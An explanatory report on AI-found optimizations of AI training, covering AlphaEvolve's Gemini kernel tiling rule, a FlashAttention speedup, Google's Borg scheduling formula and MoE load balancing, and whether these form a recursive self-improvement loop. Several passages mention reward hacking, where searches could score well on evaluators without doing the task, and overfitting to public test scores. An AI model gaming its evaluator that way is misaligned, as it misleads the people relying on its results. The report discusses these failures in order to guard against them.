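# AI-Discovered Optimizations of AI Training and Whether They Form a Feedback Loop

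## How AI models are trained and where an optimization can act

Training a large AI model is a single computation that runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and AI systems now write some of the software that runs it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a programming system that uses the company's Gemini language models, had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to help design its next AI chips.

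An AI model that speeds up the training of models seems to create a feedback loop. The strength of that loop depends on which part of training becomes faster and on what the company does with the time saved.

### One training step, layer by layer

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In one training step, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in a batch of text. The training program measures the error, called the loss, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. Nearly all the arithmetic in a step is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

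The training procedure determines what happens in each step. It includes the design of the model, the order of the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) and settings such as the size of each change. A better procedure reaches a given level of capability with less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the inverse of that computation algorithmic efficiency. By its figures, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

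The remaining layers normally don't change the mathematics of the training step, only how efficiently the machines perform it. Researchers write the procedure in a framework, a programming library such as JAX or PyTorch. The framework derives the error calculation automatically and lets researchers specify how to divide the work among chips. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) explains this for Google's own system. A better division reduces the time chips spend waiting for one another.

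The compiler then translates the researchers' code into instructions for the chip. Google's compiler, XLA, does this in stages. Mandalapu's *Decoding the JAX AI Stack* traces the route from Python code through several intermediate forms, each closer to the hardware, to bundles of machine instructions. Along the way, XLA fuses neighbouring operations, so that the result of one passes directly to the next without being written to memory and read back. An improvement to the compiler can shorten the running time of every program it applies to.

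A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The compiler generates many kernels, and engineers write others by hand where the compiler's kernels are too slow. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) notes that kernels for matrix multiplication and attention dominate running time in language models. Attention is the operation that relates each token to others in the text. A faster kernel saves time only in the part of the training step that uses it.

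The accelerator may be a graphics processor (GPU) or one of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). An improvement to its circuits saves chip area or power, which designers can use for more arithmetic units. Designing a new chip often takes years, so the improvement arrives late.

An optimization can also act on the cluster scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to individual machines. Google's is called Borg. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are free, those processors sit idle. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) calls such capacity "stranded". A better scheduler recovers it, which gives the company more capacity to run jobs even if no single training run gets faster.

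An improvement in one layer can make another perform worse. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* warns developers that a 20% gain on benchmarks is irrelevant if the new design uses the hardware 20% less efficiently. A change to the training procedure can therefore fail if no fast kernel exists for it.

### Why a kernel's speed depends on moving data

An accelerator can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. A TPU keeps most of its data in a large, slower memory and has a much smaller, faster memory beside the matrix unit. The faster memory delivers data about 22 times as quickly, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas et al., Google DeepMind, 2025).

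Two times therefore compete. Another chapter of the textbook, *All About Rooflines*, sets them out as follows:

- arithmetic time = number of operations ÷ operations per second
- transfer time = bytes moved ÷ bytes per second

A good kernel copies the next piece of data while the matrix unit works on the current one, so its total running time is close to the longer of the copying time and the computing time. Which is longer depends on the kernel's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. A TPU v5e can perform 1.97 × 10¹⁴ operations and load 8.2 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, so it needs about 240 operations per byte to keep its matrix unit busy. Below that, the achievable speed is intensity times memory bandwidth, and extra arithmetic units would not increase it. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* plots this limit for real programs so that engineers can see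 whether computation or memory bandwidth is holding them back.

Matrix multiplication can reach a high intensity because it uses every number many times. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations on 2N² input numbers. But reuse helps only while a number is still in fast memory, and large matrices do not fit there. The kernel therefore computes the result in tiles of m rows and n columns. For each tile, it loads the matching strips of the two input matrices a piece at a time, multiplies the pieces and adds up the products. If each number takes two bytes, the intensity is about mn/(m + n) operations per byte, so larger tiles reduce memory traffic.

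The effect is large. The table applies the formula to two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on a TPU v5e. It ignores the step of writing out the result, which adds little.

| Tile of the result | Operations per byte | Arithmetic time | Transfer time | Shortest total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 0.70 ms | 2.62 ms | 2.62 ms |
| 256 × 256 | 128 | 0.70 ms | 1.31 ms | 1.31 ms |
| 512 × 512 | 256 | 0.70 ms | 0.65 ms | 0.70 ms |

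The chip does the same arithmetic in every row, but the multiplication finishes almost four times as fast with the largest tiles as with the smallest. Going beyond 512 doesn't help, because the matrix unit is already working at full speed, and the tiles would eventually overflow the fast memory. No tiling, whether found by a person or an AI, can bring this multiplication below 0.70 milliseconds on this chip.

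Novikov and colleagues point out that the best tile size in practice depends on more than the formula includes, such as the shapes that suit the matrix unit, the memory that surrounding operations need and how the compiler behaves. Programmers have been automating choices of this kind since the 1980s, when work began on superoptimization, the automatic search for faster versions of a program. Autotuning, in frameworks such as Halide and TVM, searches for fast versions of a kernel within a range of options defined by people. Neural architecture search applied a similar approach to model design, and DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Language models can propose changes to arbitrary code, so the search is not limited to a predefined set of options.

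### Training and inference

Running a finished model is called inference. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must load all the parameters again for each new token. How To Scale Your Model gives an example with 200 billion parameters on 32 TPUs, where loading alone takes about 10 milliseconds per token, however fast the arithmetic is. In training, the model processes whole texts at once, so each parameter that a chip loads is used for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed therefore tends to limit the large matrix multiplications of training, while the speed of loading from memory limits inference on small batches.

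An optimization for training may do little for inference, and vice versa. Announcements do not always make clear which one improved. For example, one of AlphaEvolve's better-known results, a 32% speedup of an attention kernel, was for a model that serves users on GPUs and did not directly shorten any training run.

Training and inference overlap, however. Developers now follow the initial training on text with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Producing those answers is inference, and Gupta and Krishnan describe training and inference jobs running side by side. Faster inference lowers the cost of this phase and of running AI research assistants, including any that search for further optimizations.

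### Speedup, feedback and recursion

A speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. If a kernel's running time falls from 100 milliseconds to 81.3, the speedup is 1.23. People also write this as 23%, although the time saved is only 18.7%. The old version is called the baseline, and the same new kernel shows a larger speedup when it is compared with a slower baseline.

Research feedback occurs when an AI system improves something that developers use to build later AI systems. The 1% saving in Gemini's training is a clear example. The condition is easy to meet, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development in some way, and that AI has long done so.

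Recursive self-improvement also requires each round's gains to increase the capacity to make the next round's gains. Under a similar test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less effort, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue along a sequence of systems. Improving one component does not necessarily meet this test, because it may leave the system's general research ability unchanged, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet".

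Return per round measures the strength of the feedback. It is the further gain that one round's gain causes in the next round, divided by the first gain. If a 1% gain leads to a further 0.2%, which leads to a further 0.04%, and so on, the return is 0.2 and the gains add up to 1.25%. If the return is one, the gains stay the same size from round to round, and if it is above one, they grow.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold of this kind from a model of AI development. His version of the return is χa/σ, where a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The ratio does not include budget or staff size, so a company in Burtsev's model can progress very fast with a return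 well below one. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of recursion by itself.

Loop delay is the time between finding an optimization and using it to build the next model. Novikov and colleagues estimate that AlphaEvolve's feedback loop takes "on the order of months". In Burtsev's model, the delay does not affect whether the return exceeds one, but it limits how fast gains can compound. With a return of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a gain grows by at most a factor of 1.44 a year, no matter how many researchers or chips the company adds.

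A compiler that compiles itself is a simple example of how the definitions work. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they can run it on its own source code. If they add a rule that makes programs run faster, the compiler can apply the rule to itself, and a job that took ten minutes now takes eight. Running it on itself again produces the same compiler, because the source code hasn't changed. The compiler runs faster but has no new optimizations, so the return on the gain is zero.

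*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares this compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond, and spends the $500 it pays him annually. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% a year. To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky asks whether extra money falling from the sky would raise the man's earning rate.

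If model A writes a kernel that shortens the 100-day training run of its successor, model B, by 1%, that is research feedback under any definition. If the company ends training sooner, B arrives a day early but is otherwise the same model, with the same ability to find the next optimization. If the company uses the extra day for more training, B turns out slightly better, and perhaps slightly better at writing kernels. But further savings are also harder for B to find. If A's kernel already runs as fast as the chip's arithmetic speed allows, B cannot make that operation any faster and has to look elsewhere.

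Whether the case is recursive therefore depends on how much A's kernel helps B find the next saving. One could measure this directly by training B with and without the kernel and comparing how quickly each version finds further optimizations on the same computing budget. For a saving of 1%, the difference would probably be too small to detect.

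## AlphaEvolve and the faster kernel in Gemini's training

The 1% saving in Gemini's training came from a better rule for choosing tile sizes in one matrix multiplication kernel. AlphaEvolve found the rule by evolutionary search. It repeatedly used language models to alter the best programs found so far and kept the alterations that scored well on an automatic test.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built in 2023 to look for new mathematical constructions. FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, and Novikov and colleagues found that thousands of samples were enough. FunSearch also needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can test a candidate for hours on accelerators. This matters for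 kernels because engineers have to run a kernel on the chip to learn its real speed.

### The loop, step by step

The user supplies a working program and an evaluator, which automatically checks each candidate program for correctness and gives it one or more scores. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The code in those blocks can start as crude as a one-line function that returns a constant. AlphaEvolve always tries to raise the scores, so a user who wants a faster program has the evaluator return the running time with a minus sign, as Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* explains.

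AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

1. The database selects one earlier program as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
2. A prompt builder combines these programs and their scores with instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit, written as passages to find in the parent and new code to put in their place.
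4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the resulting program through the evaluator.
5. Promising programs enter the database with their scores, and later prompts can draw on them.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a small image classifier. The prompt contains the classifier's code and accuracy. The model's edit raises the number of layer blocks from three to six and replaces the optimizer. If accuracy improves, later edits can start from the larger classifier.

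For the 2025 results, the team used both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash is faster, so it produced more candidates, while Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The search does not change either model's parameters, and all its progress accumulates in the programs in the database. Novikov and colleagues call training later base models to match the search's results a natural next step. That would add another route for research feedback by improving the models themselves, whereas a faster kernel only speeds up their training.

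Testing one candidate can take as much as 100 hours of computing. AlphaEvolve can put candidates through tests of increasing difficulty and drop those that fail an early one. It also runs many tests at once, so a slow one doesn't hold up the rest. Another language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as a program's simplicity.

### How the database keeps variety

AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older methods, MAP-Elites and island populations, to keep the search varied. If the database always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the search would soon produce small variations on a single idea and could miss a better design that starts out slower.

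MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features other than their score and keeps the best program in each cell. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, give program length and code complexity as examples. Suppose the fastest kernel takes 80 microseconds and has 200 lines, and a new one takes 90 microseconds but has only 40 lines. A search that kept only the fastest kernel would discard the new one. MAP-Elites keeps it unless another short kernel is faster, and a later edit may bring its time down to 70 microseconds.

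An island model divides the programs into separate populations, called islands. Each island takes parents from its own population, so a program that does well on one island doesn't crowd out different approaches on the others. Programs move between islands only occasionally. FunSearch, for example, periodically emptied the worse half of its islands and restarted each with a good program from one of the surviving islands.

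Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database only as "inspired by" a combination of these methods. They don't give the features of the grid, the number of islands or how often programs move between islands. They found that using several scores often improved the one score that mattered. They tentatively suggest that programs that excel at different things tend to have different structures, and that showing the model these programs together leads it to produce more varied ideas.

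### The tiling rule for Gemini's kernel

Larger tiles reduce memory traffic, but they can also waste arithmetic. If a matrix has 1,100 rows and the kernel uses 512-row tiles, it needs three tiles. These have room for 1,536 rows, so more than a quarter of the work goes into padding. Nine 128-row tiles have room for 1,152 rows and waste less than 5% of the work, but they increase memory traffic.

Engineers traditionally choose tile sizes with an autotuner or a handwritten rule. An autotuner interrupts research because it has to time many tile sizes again whenever a shape changes. A rule calculates the tile sizes from the shape immediately, but writing a good one is slow and requires deep knowledge of the hardware. Google's experts had already written a rule for this kernel, and the team used AlphaEvolve to search for a better one.

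AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for choosing tile sizes, not the code that multiplies and adds. Different tile sizes can change the order of the additions, and with it the rounding of the last digits, but every candidate otherwise calculated the same product, so the team could score candidates on speed alone. Novikov and colleagues call this correctness "by construction". No choice of tile sizes could produce a kernel that ran faster by skipping part of the multiplication. This ruled out an obvious form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the evaluator without doing the task it was meant to measure.

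The team automatically collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users worked with. It used half of them for the search, timing each candidate rule on real TPUs, and kept the other half to test the result. Without that test, the search could have produced little more than a list of good tile sizes for the shapes used in it.

The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because the kernel accounts for a small part of it. Google has put the rule into production. Novikov and colleagues write in the white paper that the work took days of automated experiments, compared with several months of dedicated engineering, but in the accompanying announcement they estimate the engineers' time at weeks.

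The 23% speedup is relative to the experts' rule, not the best tile size for each shape. An autotuner that tried every tile size for each shape would do at least as well as any rule, so it would also have gained at least 23% over the experts' rule. The white paper doesn't compare the new rule with autotuning, so it is unclear how much more speedup is possible. If the new rule's choices are already close to the best tile sizes, a stronger model would save little more time by improving the rule.

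Novikov and colleagues also don't state how many shapes they tested, how much the speedup varied among them, or whether they measured the 23% on the half they held out. They print AlphaEvolve's full rule for scheduling data center jobs, but not the tiling rule.

### FlashAttention, an inference result

AlphaEvolve's 32% speedup of FlashAttention was for inference on GPUs, although accounts of faster training often include it. FlashAttention is a widely used method that computes attention piece by piece, so the chip doesn't have to write a very large intermediate table to slow memory. The confusion may come from the announcement, where Novikov and colleagues give a speedup of "up to" 32.5% under the heading "Enhancing AI training and inference", just after the Gemini kernel.

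This time AlphaEvolve edited intermediate code that the XLA compiler had generated. This code is meant for debugging, developers don't normally edit it, and the compiler had already optimized it heavily. AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs 15% faster. The overall speedup must lie between the two, but Novikov and colleagues don't report it.

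Edits of this kind can break the calculation, so the evaluator compared each candidate's results with those of the original code on random inputs. Because random inputs can miss rare errors, human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. This human check, which the tiling search did not need, limits how far a company could automate this sort of work. Novikov and colleagues suggest that compilers could adopt the optimizations, but they don't report that Google has used them.

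### Which parts of the system matter

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Novikov and colleagues ran their ablations on two mathematical tasks, not on kernels. The first task was finding ways to multiply small matrices with as few multiplications as possible. The full system found a method for 4 × 4 complex matrices that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. The second task was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

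| Part removed | What the system did instead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Context | Left out the background on the problem | Both |
| Evolving prompts | Stopped using instructions that the model had written for itself | Small matrices |
| Whole-file editing | Changed only one function, the loss | Small matrices |
| Larger model | Used a single small model | Small matrices |

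Every reduced version did worse than the full system on the same computing budget. The version without evolution tells us the most about the method, because it amounts to asking a model the same question repeatedly. The program behind the small-matrix results built on 15 successive edits, which a model starting afresh each time would have had to find in a single attempt.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives a less flattering picture of evolutionary search. It analysed 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematics and competitive programming. The best program in a run was typically only four to six edits from the starting program, and most of the remaining effort produced nothing useful. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edit was a change to a numerical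 setting, although changes to a program's design or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite Gideoni and colleagues, who found that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems. AlphaEvolve was not among the four systems and could still benefit greatly from evolution, but these findings make the two mathematical tasks a weak guide to what evolution added in the kernel search.

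Pelleriti and colleagues also found overfitting. They took the programs with the best public scores on the programming problems and rescored them on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. The held-out shapes in the Gemini case guard against this failure, so it matters whether the 23% speedup was measured on those shapes or on the other half.

The model-size ablation matters most for the feedback loop, because if better models make AlphaEvolve better, a saving in Gemini's training can eventually help to find the next one. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improves with the underlying model, but their ablation compares only one small model with a mixture of models.

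Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later made a closer comparison in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They ran AlphaEvolve on a fairly easy problem in analysis with either an expensive model or one that cost 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls. Assuming calls of similar length, it still cost roughly a tenth as much, a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions with any number of calls they tried. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in some cheap ones, possibly because the weaker model's odd suggestions add variety.

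A better model therefore seems to matter most where the problem is hard, and choosing tile sizes may not be a hard problem. The rule's task is narrow and the evaluator gives a precise score, so a much weaker model might have found most of the 23% speedup. If so, the next Gemini model would not find many more savings of this kind than the last one did.

### What Google has not published

Novikov and colleagues don't report how many candidates the kernel search tried, how many TPUs it used or how often it called the models. Work by Gorantala and colleagues gives a rough idea of the computing power involved. They used AlphaEvolve to speed up TPU kernels that compute on encrypted data. They had 100 TPU v5e chips and got results within 24 hours, so they used at most 2,400 chip-hours.

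A training run on 10,000 chips for 100 days takes 24 million chip-hours, so a 1% saving is 240,000 chip-hours. If the Gemini search used about as many chip-hours as the encryption search, one such run would save a hundred times that amount. This estimate leaves out the model calls and the engineers' time, but the margin is so wide that the search almost certainly saved more resources than it used.

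Setting up a search takes skilled work, as Gorantala and colleagues describe. They first had AlphaEvolve optimize a single polynomial multiplication, which did not speed up the whole computation. They got results after they let it change more of the code and scored the complete operation. In one early attempt, the evaluator did not check every value in a lookup table, so they had to extend the evaluator's checks to prevent reward hacking. A person still reviews the winning program before it goes into the software library.

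AlphaEvolve cut the running time of the main operation in their study from 10 milliseconds to 4. It rearranged a loop so that several steps could share the same data, and split a large array so that the chip could load one piece while working on another. The largest gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats. Human engineers could have made any of these edits, but they would have needed to understand both the encryption scheme and the chip to see that the conversion was unnecessary. The code is in a public library, so outsiders can inspect the edits.

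Nobody outside Google can repeat this test on the Gemini kernel, because the kernel, the users' matrix shapes and the experts' rule are all private. Outsiders can only try the same method on other problems, using open-source systems such as OpenEvolve. Google is therefore the only source for the 23% and 1% figures, though it had a good reason to measure them carefully, since it pays for the training.

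Google has also not named the Gemini models that it trained with the faster kernel. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models in its search, but without knowing which models were trained with the result, it is impossible to work out the loop delay or tell whether any of those models was later used in AlphaEvolve.

### Later results from Google and its customers

Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced this in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, repeating the earlier figures of a 23% kernel speedup and a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. In their May 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure. They list work on chips, databases and compilers, and a policy for managing cached data that was developed in two days instead of months, but they give no new figure for Gemini's training.

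AlphaEvolve does not always beat experts by a wide margin. In October 2025, the open-source compiler project LLVM (2025) posted slides covering several attempts to improve compilers. One attempt concerned inlining, where the compiler copies a function's code into the places that call it. AlphaEvolve's inlining rule began 33% behind and finished 0.2% behind, about level with the rules people had written. In preliminary tests, a rule for rewriting programs in XLA was 7% better than the manual one. On the problem of dividing a model's work among chips, AlphaEvolve ranked fourth when the team compared it with 20 contest entries.

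The largest training gains have come from customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), which announced the general release on July 9, 2026, includes a statement from the payments company Klarna that AlphaEvolve doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines and improved the model's quality. The search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. Klarna had to keep its training exactly reproducible because it works in a regulated industry.

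Doubling throughput halves the training time for the same amount of data. The doubling applies to the whole pipeline, so it should be compared with Gemini's 1%, not the 23% for a single kernel. Klarna's gain was larger partly because it let AlphaEvolve change far more than tile sizes. Its engineers mention "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". As a payments company, Klarna probably also had more room for improvement than Google, which has large teams working on the speed of Gemini's training.

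Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, had an even larger gain: according to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast in both training and inference. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) cautions that such figures all come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

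These customer results do not feed back into AI research. Klarna's project leader builds models that learn from billions of payment events, according to *Rex Lin*, a Google Cloud speaker profile. Neither such a model nor a model of atomic forces helps anyone build the next AI system, so halving Klarna's training time adds less to the feedback loop than cutting Gemini's by 1%.

New Gemini models now reach AlphaEvolve within weeks of release. Google Cloud changed the service's default model three times in four months, from Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2026 to Gemini 4 Argon on October 26, the same month Argon came out. Most of the delay in the loop must therefore be between finding an optimization and finishing a model trained with it. Google has not reported whether the newer models find larger savings on the same kernels.

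Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* summarizes interviews from November 2026 in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed Gemini's recent progress to recursive self-improvement. He said that AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models, but that a complete cycle without people is still far off. Google did not disclose how large that part is, or how much of Gemini's improvement came from automated research in general or faster kernels in particular.

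## Scheduling and load balancing in data centers

An early version of AlphaEvolve found a scoring rule for Borg, Google's cluster scheduler. Google has used the rule since at least May 2024, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Few AI-found optimizations have run for so long at such a scale, but much of the computing it recovers has little to do with AI training.

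### How capacity becomes stranded

Google's cluster manager, Borg, runs hundreds of thousands of jobs, from Gmail and web search to batch jobs that process data for days. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) explains how Borg assigns jobs to machines. Borg first finds the machines that meet a job's requirements and have enough room for it, then scores those machines and picks one.

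Jobs need processors and memory in different proportions, which makes it hard to choose a good machine for each one. On a machine with 32 processors and 128 GB of memory, two jobs that each need 4 processors and 64 GB will use all the memory, leaving the other 24 processors stranded until one of the jobs ends.

Google measures stranded resources by simulating the addition of a typical mix of new virtual machines until no more fit, then counting whatever is still free (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024, *LAVA*). Finding the best packing is computationally hard even with full information, and Borg has to place each job without information about which jobs will arrive next.

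Google's engineers had worked on this problem for years. Borg originally spread jobs over all its machines, which left room for sudden increases in load but few machines with space for a large job. The opposite policy, best fit, fills machines as tightly as possible. This keeps some machines empty for large jobs, but causes trouble when a job needs more than its owner requested. The engineers then wrote a hybrid rule to reduce stranding, and it packed jobs 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. AlphaEvolve started from the rule then in production, so the 0.7% comes on top of earlier human improvements.

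### The rule AlphaEvolve found

Let c be the number of processors the job needs divided by the number the machine has free, and let m be the same fraction for memory. The rule is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero, is the best choice. For a job that needs 4 processors and 8 GB, three machines compare as follows:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after placing the job |
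|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 processors, 8 GB |
| 4 processors, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | Nothing |
| 5 processors, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.125 | about −7.5 | 1 processor, 56 GB |

The third machine scores worst because the job would leave it with 56 GB of free memory but only one free processor. The terms m/c and c/m produce this penalty. Their sum is 2 when the job takes the same fraction of the free processors and the free memory, and it grows as the two fractions move apart.

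The other two terms, c + m, lower the score of machines that the job would nearly fill. They subtract at most 2 points, while the penalty for a mismatch has no upper limit. A machine where one fraction is more than about 3.7 times the other scores below every machine with matching proportions, even one that the job would fill completely.

The third machine is a very good fit for a job that needs 1 processor and 12 GB of memory, scoring about −2.4 compared with about −7 for the first machine. The rule prevents stranding by sending jobs that need a lot of memory to machines with memory to spare.

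The second machine fits the original job exactly, with nothing stranded, yet it scores lower than the half-used first machine. Novikov and colleagues give no theoretical reason for this. They describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it might save less in another company's data centers.

### How well the 0.7% holds up

The team scored candidate rules by running them in a simulator on historical snapshots of jobs and machines from Google's data centers. They then tested the top-scoring rule on recent workloads not used in the search. It outperformed the production rule, so Google deployed it across the fleet. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results.

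The 0.7% saving is stronger evidence than a benchmark result because Google measured it in daily operation. Verma and colleagues report that one copy of Borg typically manages 10,000 machines, so the saving for a group that size is equivalent to 70 extra machines. But Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the figure, how much it varies between data centers, or how it divides between processors and memory.

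The search was also fairly safe because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. A bad candidate rule could waste capacity, but it could not put a job on a machine without room for it.

Borg's other priorities limit how much any packing rule can save. According to Ling and colleagues, Borg compares machines on one criterion at a time and moves on to the next only to break a tie. Packing is among the last criteria, so that it never overrides goals such as spreading a service over several power supplies.

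Ling and colleagues improved Borg's packing in a more conventional way. They trained a model to predict how long each virtual machine would run and designed algorithms that use these predictions and correct the wrong ones. In production, the algorithms increased the share of empty machines by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points, and they estimate that one point can be equivalent to 1% of a cluster's capacity. These results are for cloud customers' virtual machines, so they are not directly comparable with a fleet-wide average, but they suggest that 0.7% is an ordinary gain for scheduling research.

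### Why Google chose a formula

Novikov and colleagues also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to place jobs by trial and error. They report that AlphaEvolve's rule performed better but give no figures. They also valued having a rule that engineers could read.

If a job lands on the wrong machine, an engineer can calculate each machine's score by hand and see which term in the formula caused the mistake. With a neural network, the reason would be spread over thousands or millions of parameters. An engineer can also check in advance how the formula handles very large or very small jobs. This matters for Borg because a scheduling fault could disrupt almost everything Google runs.

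Google allows learned models inside Borg. Ling and colleagues built one into the scheduler, where a prediction typically takes 9 microseconds. But their model only estimates how long a virtual machine will run, and algorithms written by people choose where to place the machine.

The formula is only a few lines of code, and finding it did not take a very advanced model. It had already been in production for over a year when Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, so a model older than Gemini 2.0, which came out in December 2024, must have found it. Novikov and colleagues give no newer figure for Borg in their May 2026 review, although Gemini had improved greatly by then.

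### What the rule does for AI training

The 0.7% is an average over all of Google's work, and the rule considers only processors and memory. Gemini trains on TPUs, which Borg assigns in a different way, so the figure does not mean that Google has 0.7% more computing power for training.

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Borg schedules large training jobs on the TPU v4. The chips are grouped into cubes of 64, and each cube contains 16 machines. The user requests a three-dimensional arrangement of chips, Borg selects enough free cubes, and optical switches connect them in the requested shape. Because a large job takes whole cubes, a rule for fitting several jobs into one machine offers little improvement.

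Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues treat TPU scheduling as a separate packing problem in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*. They measure the share of the fleet's chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once. This share is above 95% for jobs of every size, so even a perfect scheduler could give jobs at most about 5% more chip time.

The Borg rule can still help training indirectly. Ordinary processors prepare training data, and Google also uses them to compile some TPU programs. Extra processors speed up training only if TPUs were idle until this work finished. Otherwise, Google saves money on ordinary servers and may or may not spend that money on AI.

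### Balancing the load between GPUs

Load balancing between GPUs has a more direct effect on AI models. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts are on different GPUs, which have to wait for one another before the next layer can start. If one GPU holds several heavily used experts, the others sit idle until it finishes.

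A load balancer copies popular experts and assigns each copy to a GPU. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published the balancer it uses in production for its V3 and R1 models, according to *LLM Serving Needs Mathematical Optimization and Algorithmic Foundations, Not Just Heuristics* (2026). The program sorts the experts by load and places them one at a time on the least busy GPU with space, using a slow Python loop.

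In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve to look for a faster version. They also had access to private code from an unnamed leading AI company. Two months later, their follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), repeated the search with newer models and two more evolutionary systems. The times below are for one rebalancing.

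| Program | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published code | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| The AI company's private code | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Best program from the search | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |
| Reported speedup over the private code | 5.0x | 13.0x |

The October search used two of Google's smaller models, took about five hours, and cost less than $10. The size of the October speedup is uncertain because the times reported in the paper work out to 5.3x, but a summary table lists only 2x.

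Both searches replaced the loop with a zigzag assignment. Suppose six experts with loads of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 are to be placed on three GPUs. The program gives the first three experts to GPUs A, B and C, and the next three to C, B and A, so each GPU has a load of 70. Because an expert's place depends only on its rank by load, the program can calculate all the places at once.

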